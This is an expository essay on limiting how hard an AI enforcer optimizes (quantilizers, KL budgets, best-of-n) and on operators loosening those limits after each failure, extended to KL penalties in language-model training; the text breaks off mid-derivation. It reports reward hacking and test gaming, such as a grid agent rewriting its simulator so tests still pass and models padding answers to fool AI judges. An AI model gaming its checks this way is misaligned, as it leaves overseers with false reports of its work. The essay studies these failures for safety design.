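# Loosening an AI enforcer's optimization limits after each failure, and whether the limits are ever restored

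## What the limits are, and what it means to loosen one after a failure

An AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system with a narrow mandate to stop a defined class of violations, such as the shipment of a banned chemical. To keep it safe, designers can limit how hard it optimizes, meaning how far it searches for the action that scores best against its goal. Its operators can adjust this limit. They may loosen it each time a violator gets through, in order to catch the next one, and never tighten it again in the quiet periods between failures.

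That risk is an inference from the mathematics of the limits and from the history of other limits that people loosened under pressure, in law, war, banking and AI training. No one has observed it in an AI enforcer, and very little writing addresses it directly.

### Why an enforcer would have a limit

An enforcer would work towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. Proxies tend to work in ordinary conditions and fail in extreme ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable enough agent therefore relaxes the thresholds, then rewrites the simulator so that the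 tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but increases the danger of a large blackout.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, random or simple behavior is safe, and catastrophe results from competence. Under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy makes things far worse than they were at the start, unless the designers put an impractically large amount of information into the proxy. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers supply, some combination of proxy and restraint leads to a better outcome than the starting point. The theorem proves that this combination exists but doesn't show the designers how to find it, and Marklund and colleagues add that restraint also reduces what the system can achieve.

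Restraint of this kind is generally called mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of an AI system told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. The limit has to apply to the search as well as to the goal, because a system whose goal is capped at one car can still use enormous resources to go from 99.9% to 99.99% sure that it has painted the car.

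### The quantile threshold

The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It starts from a base distribution, a set of actions weighted by how likely a trusted actor is to take them. For an enforcer, the trusted actor might be an experienced human investigator. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original weights. A lower q is a looser limit. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the investigator, and as q approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action the investigator might conceivably take.

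Taylor proved a bound on the harm this can do. Suppose each action has some hidden cost, zero or more, that the score leaves out. A quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. Multiplying by the cost of each action and adding up gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains that the hidden cost is at most 10 times the investigator's own at q = 0.1, and at most 100 times at q = 0.01. This limit is useful because it holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is.

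The bound is relative to the base distribution, though, so whether ten times the base risk is tolerable depends on how small that risk is. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which matters for an enforcer that acts every day. If the harm comes from a combination of two separate decisions, each at q = 0.1, the multiple for the pair can reach 100. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also needs a ceiling on how far the score can underrate an action. Without that ceiling, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

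A small example shows what happens as q falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system with three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, at 2%, and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but a flaw in the scoring gives it the top score. Running a quantilizer on those numbers gives the following averages:

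| q | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The first loosening, from 1 to 0.5, is a real improvement. The later ones do damage, and the last is disastrous. The average score never falls (it rises very slightly from 0.5 to 0.1), so operators who watched only the score would see no reason to stop.

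### The KL budget

A second way to limit an enforcer is to cap how far its overall behavior may move from the base distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the system and its probability under the base distribution, averaged over the actions the system takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means identical behavior. A KL budget is the largest divergence the designers allow, so raising it loosens the limit.

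A quantilizer lies log(1/q) from its base on this scale, because every action it might take has 1/q times its original probability, which makes every logarithm in the average log(1/q). (If the cutoff falls in the middle of a single action, the figure is slightly lower.) The distance is 2.30 nats at q = 0.1 and 4.61 nats at q = 0.01. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, uses the same quantity, −log(q), as a measure of optimization power.

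The quantile threshold limits how much more likely each action can become, while the KL budget limits only an average, so it can allow a much larger increase for a rare action. Suppose the investigator would choose a disastrous action one time in a million. At q = 0.1, the enforcer can choose it at most one time in 100,000. A KL budget of 2.30 nats, though it sounds equivalent, allows a policy that chooses the disastrous action one time in five and otherwise behaves exactly like the investigator. Whether a real system would adopt that policy depends on how highly its proxy scores the disastrous action.

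### The search limit

The third limit caps how many candidate plans the system may generate and compare. In its simplest form, best-of-n sampling, the system draws n plans from the base distribution, scores each one, and carries out the plan with the highest score. At n = 1 there is no optimization, and raising n loosens the limit.

This is also the limit engineers can most easily build today. *Quantilization*, another LessWrong reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply under a newsletter post from the research group Forethought says that how to train one is an open problem. A reader commenting on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

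The search limit implies the other two. A plan must be among the n draws to be chosen, so best-of-n chooses no plan more than n times as often as the base distribution does, and n replaces 1/q in the cost bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of log(n) − (n − 1)/n nats on the KL divergence.

| Setting | Distance from the base, in nats | Largest multiple for any one action |
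|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Best of 10 | at most 1.40 | 10 |
| q = 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 |
| Best of 100 | at most 3.62 | 100 |
| KL budget of 2.30 | at most 2.30 | no fixed multiple |

In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of standard best-of-n on a set of school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n, the amount of search, increases. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls. The researchers prove that for best-of-n the true value has at most one turning point, so it can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

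The experiment closest to an enforcer adds a safety check. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that generate n candidates, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the highest-scoring survivor. In its toy problem, 1% of candidates are unsafe but pass the filter, and their scores are erratic, so a few are very high. The system returned an unsafe result 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. The filter was no worse with more candidates, but the search was more likely to include an unsafe one that passed the filter and scored highest.

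With real language models the effect was much smaller. Going from 1 candidate to 256 raised the rate of unsafe answers from 9.1% to 13.4%, but when Wachi and colleagues used a different scoring model, the rate fell to 6.8%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the theory behind such reversals. Harder selection keeps helping if the largest errors in the proxy are rarer than the largest real differences in value, but becomes useless and then harmful if those errors are more common. Loosening therefore does not always make a system more dangerous. To predict whether it will, operators would need to know how the errors behave among very rare actions, which are the ones they have the least data about.

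### What the operators see after a breach

A breach is a violation that the enforcer was meant to stop and did not. Suppose an enforcer has to intercept shipments of a banned chemical, and its base distribution is the actions customs investigators might take. A smuggler hides a shipment so well that only 1% of those actions would catch it. With q = 0.1, the enforcer picks at random from the top-scoring 10%, so even if the scoring ranks that 1% at the top, it has a one in ten chance of stopping the shipment.

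The inquiry after the failure will correctly find that an enforcer at q = 0.01 would have stopped the shipment with certainty. The operators can lower q, and they can point to a date, a shipment and perhaps a list of victims as reasons to do so. The protection they give up is harder to see. If an investigator wrongly cuts off a hospital's supplier in one decision out of 10,000, the enforcer could do so in up to one out of 1,000 at the old setting and one out of 100 at the new one. Raising this upper bound has no immediate visible effect, and the harm may never occur.

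Gillen, writing on mild optimization, concedes that his own version of the limit "will limit capabilities in a way that will be tempting to bypass", and quotes an older warning that programmers might get around an inconvenient safety measure in cases that merely seem safe. Both remarks concern a limit that hinders useful work. A breach creates more pressure to loosen the limit, because somebody has been hurt and the limit is part of the reason.

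Operators face no similar pressure to tighten the limit again. If a quiet year follows, they cannot easily tell whether the looser limit deterred smugglers or there were few to deter. An official who restores the old limit also risks being blamed for the next breach, but risks very little by leaving it alone. If operators respond to the next breach by loosening the limit again from its new level, the changes compound.

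### Telling a ratchet from a recalibration

From here on, loosening means any change that permits more optimization or more power, such as a lower q, a larger KL budget, more search or, in the historical cases, a weaker legal limit. Restoration means returning a loosened limit to its earlier level. A ratchet is a process in which a limit is loosened after failures but not restored during quiet periods. Historians of government also use the word for taxes and controls that outlast the wars they were introduced for.

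Sometimes the old limit was wrong, and a permanent change to correct it is a recalibration rather than a ratchet. Carey's experiments with quantilizers show that this can happen. The quantilizers were trained on human demonstrations of three simple computer games, each with a deliberately flawed score. In all three, they did better by the true measure than systems that maximized the flawed score. Plain imitation did somewhat better still in two of the games. In the third, where the player controls a hopping robot, the very loose setting of q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, and tighter settings brought little gain. An operator who had started that robot at q = 0.5 would have been right to loosen the limit permanently.

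Gillen argues that designers should set q based on the proxy's reliability, which they can estimate by testing it on fresh data. On that view, better evidence about the proxy is a good reason to lower q permanently. A breach usually provides no such evidence. It shows that the enforcer was too weak to stop one violator, but it doesn't make the scoring of rare and extreme actions any more trustworthy. A breach can still justify recalibration in some cases, for example if the designers chose the old level based on an estimate of the violators' skill that the breach proves false.

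The later sections test for a ratchet by checking whether the limit returned once the reason people gave at the time for loosening it had passed. They don't rely on whether the change was called a recalibration, because people who want to keep a loosened limit can always call it that afterwards. If the operators lower q to 0.01 to catch a particular smuggling ring and the police break up the ring, there was a ratchet if q stays at 0.01 without fresh evidence that 0.1 was a mistake, but not if q goes back to 0.1. When a limit comes back only part of the way, the size of the remaining gap matters. Some reasons have no clear end, such as a threat of terrorism that rises and falls for decades. The test is inconclusive in those cases, and it makes more sense to ask whether anyone ever had to decide, on a fixed date, that the looser limit was still necessary.

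## A worked model of an enforcer that loosens after every breach

A small numerical model shows how quickly repeated loosening compounds. Suppose each decision by an experienced investigator has a 0.001 chance of causing serious unintended harm, such as cutting off a hospital's supplier, and the operators start the enforcer at q = 0.1. By Taylor's bound, each of the enforcer's decisions then has at most a 0.01 chance of causing such harm. After every breach, the operators halve q. A real agency probably wouldn't follow such a crude rule, but it makes the arithmetic easy to check.

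| Breaches so far | q | Distance from the base, in nats | Upper bound on the chance of serious harm, per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 3.69 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 4.38 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.00625 | 5.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.003125 | 5.77 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.0015625 | 6.46 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.00078125 | 7.15 | 1.28 |

Six breaches raise the bound from 0.01 to 0.64. If the enforcer makes 100 decisions a year, it could cause up to one serious harm a year at the start and up to 64 a year after the sixth breach. The investigator would cause one serious harm every ten years.

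The seventh breach raises the bound to 1.28. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. Harmful actions make up 0.1% of what the investigator might do, and the enforcer now picks from the top 0.078%. If a flaw in the scoring ranks the harmful actions highest, every action in that top 0.078% is harmful.

Every loosening is the same size when measured in nats, because each halving of q adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the distance from the base. The operators could therefore approve the sixth loosening on the grounds that it is no bigger than the first, even though the first adds 0.01 to the bound and the sixth adds 0.32.

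These figures are upper bounds on the chance of harm. If the score is unrelated to the hidden harm, the chance stays at 0.001 however low q goes. It reaches the upper bound only if harmful actions score best, and the operators don't know how those actions score.

### Ten years of a one-way rule

Suppose that 5% of months bring a breach whatever the limit is. Some smugglers may use methods that no investigator's action would uncover, and others will adapt to whatever the enforcer does. (*Take Goodhart Seriously* discusses a milder version of this problem, in which a recommendation system changes the tastes of the users it is trying to predict.)

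Over ten years, or 120 months, the operators loosen the limit six times on average, and after six loosenings the bound is 0.64. There is a 39% chance of seven or more breaches, which leaves no bound. The rule never raises q, so as long as breaches continue, q eventually falls below any level the designers might name.

The drift is much slower if loosening works. Suppose the chance of a breach starts at 10% a month and halves each time q is halved. The average wait for a breach is then 10 months, then 20, then 40, and the seventh breach comes after 1,270 months on average, or more than a century. The drift therefore comes mainly from breaches that loosening can't prevent. The operators give up some protection after each one and gain nothing in return.

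### Adding a step back

In this version of the model, the operators also tighten the limit. They still double 1/q after a breach, but after each quiet month they divide it by 2^(1/9), about 1.08, never taking it below its starting value of 10. Nine quiet months undo one breach, so the loosening and tightening cancel out when 10% of months have a breach.

The next table gives the average position after ten years, counted in halvings of q from the starting point.

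| Months with a breach, whatever the limit | One-way rule | Two-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 12 | 2.7 |
| 15% | 18 | 7.7 |

At 5%, the limit is fully back at q = 0.1 in slightly more than half of all months, and in the long run the bound exceeds 1 in only about one month in 5,000. At 15%, the two-way rule still keeps loosening the limit, because there are too few quiet months to reverse the effect of the breaches, and the whole bound is used up within ten years. At 10%, the limit tends to wander upward despite the balance, because runs of breaches raise it but runs of quiet months can't take it below its starting point.

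In practice, only some breaches would depend on the limit. Suppose a breach that no setting could stop occurs in 5% of months, and one that the starting limit lets through occurs in another 15%, with this second figure falling in proportion to q. The operators loosen the limit until the total is down to 10%, at q = 0.033, where the bound is 0.03. The limit then fluctuates around that level. This result is reasonable, since the original limit was too tight to meet a 10% target. But if unavoidable breaches occurred in 12% of months, no value of q could bring the total down to 10%, and the limit would loosen forever.

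The two-way rule in effect sets a target for how often breaches may happen. For a target rate r, the operators divide 1/q by 2^(r/(1 − r)) after each quiet month. With a target of 1%, it takes 99 quiet months to undo one breach. With a target of zero, the exponent is zero, so quiet months change nothing and the rule becomes the one-way rule. A minister who promises that no shipment will ever get through again has therefore chosen the one-way rule, probably without knowing it. Any target below the unavoidable breach rate eventually has the same effect, and nobody can be sure what that rate is.

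### Published two-way rules

Engineers already use two-way rules when they train AI systems. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced a widely used training method, describes one that adjusts a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far an update moves the model from its previous version. The penalty doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times its target and halves if it is less than two-thirds of the target.

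Later versions vary the details. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps the doubling and halving but confines the penalty to a fixed range of 0.01 to 5. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) changes the penalty by at most 2% at a time. It uses an adjustable penalty because models trained with the same fixed one had sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the original. *Pixelis* (2026) keeps the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20, using a controller that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error.

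Unlike the enforcer's rule, these rules don't ratchet, because they respond to the distance rather than to failures. A wrong answer during training doesn't lower the penalty. An enforcer built the same way would stay at about 2.30 nats however many smugglers got through. The operators could still raise the target by hand, and a breach would give them the same reason to do it.

A closer match comes from statistics. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, study forecasts that give a range of values, where the range should contain the true value 90% of the time. A fixed method for setting the range can start to miss too often when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès widen the range after each miss and narrow it slightly after each hit:

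new setting = old setting + γ × (target miss rate − 1 if the forecast missed, or − 0 if it did not).

The setting is the miss rate that the method aims for next, so a lower setting means a wider range. With a target of 10% and a step size of γ, a miss lowers the setting by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the enforcer model. In tests on stock market volatility, a fixed method failed to cover the swings in the mortgage company Fannie Mae's shares during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

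Gibbs and Candès also prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever the data look like. The proof works because a fully loosened forecast can't miss. Once the setting falls below zero, the range includes every possible value, so the next forecast must hit and the setting must rise again.

No value of q guarantees that the enforcer will succeed, in the way that an infinitely wide range is guaranteed to contain the outcome. Even with q close to zero, the enforcer can only take actions that an investigator might take, so a smuggler whose method defeats all of those will get through every time, and nothing will then push q back up. An enforcer with almost no limit may also be dangerous, while an infinitely wide forecast is only useless.

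The guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. With the step size that Gibbs and Candès use, the gap between the actual and target miss rates is at most about 181 divided by the number of rounds, which is less than 2 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts. After 120 monthly reviews of an enforcer, this bound would be above 1, which guarantees nothing because two rates can't differ by more than 1.

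Bigger steps would speed this up, but Gibbs and Candès warn that they make the setting swing between extremes, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) calls the method's performance highly sensitive to step size. Smaller steps would slow an enforcer's drift. If the operators raised 1/q by 10% after a breach instead of doubling it, and shrank the quiet-month step to match, the limit would take about seven times as long to drift the same distance, and the balance point would still be 10%.

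### What the operators see and what they miss

All of these rules use, or could use, breaches as input, but none uses the harms that the limit prevents, because prevented harms leave no events to count.

Harms that do happen can also take a long time to show up in the figures. Suppose the enforcer takes ten decisions a month, and one loosening has doubled its true chance of serious harm per decision from 0.001 to 0.002. With one breach every 20 months, the operators see about 200 decisions before the next breach. They would see no serious harm in those decisions 67% of the time, compared with 82% if the loosening had made no difference. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence that the loosening was safe. To be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below even 0.01, they would need about 300 decisions in a row without serious harm, which would take two and a half years.

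The performance figures they do have are likely to be encouraging. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes this problem in best-of-n sampling. The chosen answer matches or beats an ordinary one on the proxy score with probability n/(n + 1), so raising n from 10 to 100 lifts this win rate from 91% to 99%. The same change more than triples the possible shortfall in true quality, which grows with the square root of n. The paper's method adds random noise to the selection. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, the amount by which the system overrates its chosen answer levels off as n grows. Operators of an enforcer that used this method would gain little by raising n, but they could still turn down the noise.

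*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, criticizes quantilizers on similar grounds. It describes the chosen level of risk as "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance" while the danger rises. The eventual failure may come suddenly, with no sign of trouble at tighter settings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers need a limit based on principle because nobody can locate this breaking point in advance. That may well be right, but a limit justified only by a theorem would be hard to defend after a breach.

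### The case for loosening

A breach is still some evidence that the limit is too tight. Suppose a sound limit would be breached in 5% of months and an overly tight one in 10%, and the operators initially think the two are equally likely. After one breach, the odds are two to one that the limit is too tight, which is a fair reason to consider changing it.

Quiet months are evidence that the limit is sound. Each one multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.95/0.90, so about 13 of them cancel out one breach. Operators who loosen the limit because a breach is evidence against it should therefore be willing to tighten it after a quiet year. This argument supports a two-way rule that tightens in small steps, but not a one-way rule, which ignores the evidence from quiet months.

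In the earlier example, only 1% of the investigator's actions would catch the smuggler. If the scoring ranks those actions at the top, the first three halvings of q raise the enforcer's chance of catching the smuggler from 10% to 20%, 40% and then 80%, and the fourth raises it to 100%. Each of the first three halvings doubles both this chance and the bound on harm, because both come from making rare actions more common. After the fourth, further halvings can't improve the chance of catching this smuggler, but they keep doubling the bound. The first few changes might well be worth making, especially if the shipments are very dangerous.

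*Embedded Agency* describes a way to set the limit that makes it clearer what the operators would be changing. The designers get q by dividing the estimated average hidden cost of the base distribution (the base risk) by the risk they can accept. With a base risk of 0.001 and an acceptable risk of 0.01, q is 0.1, the model's starting value. To justify q = 0.05, the operators would have to say that they now accept a risk of 0.02, or that the base distribution is twice as safe as they had thought. A breach might persuade them of the first claim if it showed that the violations were worse than expected, but it is hard to see how it could support the second. The method's weakness, as the survey notes, is that nobody has a good way to estimate the base risk or choose the acceptable one.

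### Carey's theorems and experiments

Carey's 2019 paper gives the most direct evidence on whether a lower q helps. It divides an action's true value into the score the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. Its only assumption about the human demonstrators is that their hidden losses average at most k. The designers' best choice then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

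Suppose it can be arbitrarily bad but never better than a ceiling c. In this case a quantilizer offers the best guarantee available:

expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

If c is zero and one serious harm counts as a loss of 1, the k/q term is the bound from the model. Raising c to just 0.001 increases the guaranteed limit on losses from 0.010 to 0.019 at the start, and from 0.64 to 1.28 after six breaches. The limit rises because demonstrators with some hidden good results could also have caused more hidden harm and still have the same average. A score that only slightly underrates good actions therefore weakens the guarantee about as much as one extra breach does.

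However, if hidden benefits are unbounded but no single action can have a hidden loss above c, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation, never from a setting in between. This is a theoretical argument for loosening. If the worst thing an enforcer could do was to hold a parcel for a day, its designers might be right to remove the optimization limit altogether. If neither hidden losses nor hidden benefits are bounded, the enforcer already had no guarantee at q = 0.1, so moving to 0.05 does not remove one.

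Carey's three experiments differed in how much data the quantilizers had and in how the full optimizers went wrong.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Misleading score | What the full optimizer did | Demonstrations left at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 38 |
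| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 4 |

The quantilizers clearly outperformed imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01, where the theoretical guarantee did not apply. It applied only in Video Pinball, since trapping the ball could lose value but never add any, and there the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's explanation for the Hopper gain is that leaning forward correlated with hopping well among human players, so selecting the demonstrations with the most lean also selected good hopping.

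This weakly supports the claim that loosening can help. At q = 0.01, the Video Pinball system had about four games to learn from, so its poor results may reflect a shortage of data more than any flaw in the score. The paper's description of its methods also gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but its results include 0.1 and 0.01. The experiments compare fixed values of q, with no changes in response to failures, so they can't show whether failures are a good guide to when q should change.

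Carey's systems were tiny by current standards (in two of the tasks, the networks had two layers of 20 units each), but newer work on language models also finds that the outcome depends on the quality of the score. *Privacy Without Regret* relates the shortfall from best-of-n to the size of the proxy's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with another AI model as the grader, and checked the results against a separate medical benchmark. With a weak grader, the models' quality peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. With a strong grader, quality was still improving when training ended.

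Longer training differs from a lower q, but both let a system optimize its score harder. The researchers could see the decline because they had an independent benchmark and a panel of stronger graders. Operators with similar checks on their enforcer wouldn't have to use breaches as their guide.

### Whether the quantile threshold was ever a real limit

In online discussions of quantilizers, some critics doubt that q limits very much to begin with, arguing that a quantilizer with a vast enough set of strategies is already close to a full optimizer. If the base distribution makes every possible sequence of motor commands to a robot equally likely, nearly all of those sequences would leave the robot twitching on the floor, so the designers would need an astronomically small q to get any useful work out of it. If q is 2^(−n), the robot does about as well as an optimizer that chooses the best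 of all the plans that fit in n bits. When n runs into the hundreds, those plans can be very elaborate.

The danger of full optimization over a huge set of strategies depends on how their scores are distributed. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) calculate the probability that a system maximizing financial returns will choose an unethical strategy, assuming that unethical strategies appear to have slightly higher or more variable returns. If returns follow a bell curve, this probability approaches 1 as the number of strategies grows, even if very few of them are unethical.

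If extreme returns are much more common than a bell curve allows, the probability levels off. In one of Beale and colleagues' examples, full optimization multiplies the odds of an unethical choice by about 17. For the enforcer, whose base risk is 0.001, that would mean a 1.7% chance of harm with no limit, far below the 64% ceiling after six breaches. Beale and colleagues recommend sampling the strategies to find out which kind of distribution applies, but warn against trusting the estimates too closely.

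The critics are right about the robot, but their argument is much weaker for an enforcer that starts from human behavior. An investigator's typical action is already useful, so q doesn't have to be tiny. At q = 0.1 the enforcer has about 3.3 bits of choice, and each halving of q adds one more. Even after seven breaches it has only 10.3 bits, roughly enough to pick the best of 1,300 things an investigator might do.

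That protection depends on keeping the same base distribution. Suppose the operators leave the official limit, q, at 0.1 but widen the set of allowed actions, so that the base chance of serious harm rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The bound then rises from 0.01 to 0.1, a larger increase than three breaches would have caused.

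## KL limits in language-model training

Developers of language models regularly make the kind of change just described. They limit how far training can move a model with a number much like the enforcer's KL budget. Some keep the number but change the point from which they measure that distance. Others have dropped the limit, and at least one of those teams later restored it.

### How the penalty works

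Developers usually train a language model to imitate good answers, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

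The reward model is a proxy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a language model trained on this reward alone may exploit its errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, and it serves as the base distribution. The number β (beta) sets how large the penalty is for moving away from it, so a lower β is a looser limit. Unlike a KL budget, the penalty sets no maximum distance, so the model can move arbitrarily far if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

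The ideal solution to this trade-off has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose one answer scores 0.1 more than another. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer over the other by e, about 2.7. With β at 0.02, it multiplies them by e⁵, about 148. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score, but this offers limited protection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every possible word some probability, so even very strange answers start slightly above zero.

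### Whether the penalty prevents over-optimization

The evidence is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained language models against an AI judge, using KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as well as no penalty, and checked the results with a stronger judge. The stronger judge found similar reward hacking in every case, meaning that the models had learned to score well with the first judge without giving better answers. The paper notes that this agrees with a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the penalty did not measurably improve true quality.

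*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the penalty mattered a great deal. The researchers trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems in two ways. In one, a simple rule checked the final answer. In the other, an AI judge of the same size graded the work with access to the correct answer.

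| Training | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 72.4% | 55.5% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference with the rule, but with the judge, training without the penalty destroyed the model's ability to answer correctly while the judge's scores rose. Ackermann and colleagues saw a model fill its answers with extra brackets and new HTML tags, which led the judge to score them too highly.

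These figures seem to come from single runs, and the result was less dramatic in a model a third of the size. In that model, the penalty raised accuracy only from 20.7% to 24.2% with the judge and lowered it from 52.1% to 44.2% with the rule. The penalty can therefore be worth keeping when the reward is easy to fool, but it can reduce accuracy otherwise.

### Removing the penalty

*DAPO*, published in March 2025 by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes how to train a model to solve competition mathematics through long written reasoning. The team dropped the KL penalty. They argued that RLHF tries to adjust a model's behavior while keeping it close to where it started, but a model learning to reason at length has to change a lot, so the restriction "is not necessary". To avoid reward hacking, they also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct final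 answer and −1 for any other.

The resulting model scored 50 on a difficult American mathematics contest, while a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point for twice as many steps scored 47. The paper lists how much each of its techniques contributed as the score rose from 30 to 50, but the list doesn't include removing the penalty, so the paper doesn't show that the removal helped.

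The team kept another limit, clipping, which removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. They also loosened this limit, raising the maximum increase from the usual 20% to 28%, because a word with a 1% probability could previously rise only to 1.2%. Clipping compares the model with its own previous version, so it limits how much the model changes in each round but not in total. A probability that grows by 28% a round is about 140 times as high after 20 rounds.

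*CARE-RFT* (2026) explains more fully why the penalty hinders learning. The penalty becomes extremely large for any word to which the reference model assigns a very low probability, yet new ways of reasoning may depend on those words. In the paper's experiments, models trained without the penalty improved more at mathematics, while those trained with it kept their factual accuracy and calibrated confidence.

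A rule-based reward does not remove the risk entirely. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward and no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of questions and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. The loss is small, but training had started to favor questions the model could already answer.

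In another case, developers restored the KL penalty after removing it. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. They found that training could easily collapse without the penalty, and that a β of only 0.0001, one five-hundredth of the value in the school mathematics experiment, prevented this. They suggest the problem may be specific to this kind of task.

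The tiny penalty did not stop reward hacking. When Liao and colleagues rewarded a model for writing down its observations before answering, it sometimes left the observations section empty. When they added a reward for length, it padded its answers with extra formatting tags.

Liao and colleagues had a strong reason to restore the limit because the failure appeared during training, on a chart they were already watching. An enforcer's operators would get no such signal if a looser limit only made a rare harm more likely.

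By the test for a ratchet, *DAPO*'s change looks more like a recalibration. The team dropped the penalty because the task required a large change in the model and a rule could check the answers. Both reasons still hold for competition mathematics, but they would not hold if developers copied the method to a task with an AI judge that is easy to fool. A habit of leaving out the penalty would then be a ratchet, and the fall to 1.9% shows how much harm it could do.

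### Moving the reference

Developers can also keep the penalty but change the reference model it measures distance from. *Scaling Up RL*, a July 2025 report from the chip company NVIDIA, argues against removing the penalty, at least for models that can already reason well. NVIDIA's team kept β at 0.0001 while training a small model for a long time. As the model moved away from the reference, the penalty began to outweigh the reward and progress slowed. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, which reset the measured distance to zero.

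The team reset the reference model particularly when test scores fell sharply or stopped improving. The first stage of training ended with unstable behavior and falling scores, so the team reset the reference model and continued with the same settings, and the scores began to rise again. By the end of training, the model had gained 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles over its starting point. Each reset also cleared the training algorithm's record of its recent updates, so the recovery may not have come from the new reference model alone.

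Ackermann and colleagues work out what repeated resets do to the limit. Suppose that each round of training reaches its ideal solution, which then becomes the reference for the next round, and that the reward doesn't change. The probabilities are then proportional to:

- after round 1, original × exp(reward / β);
- after round 2, original × exp(reward / β) × exp(reward / β), or original × exp(2 × reward / β);
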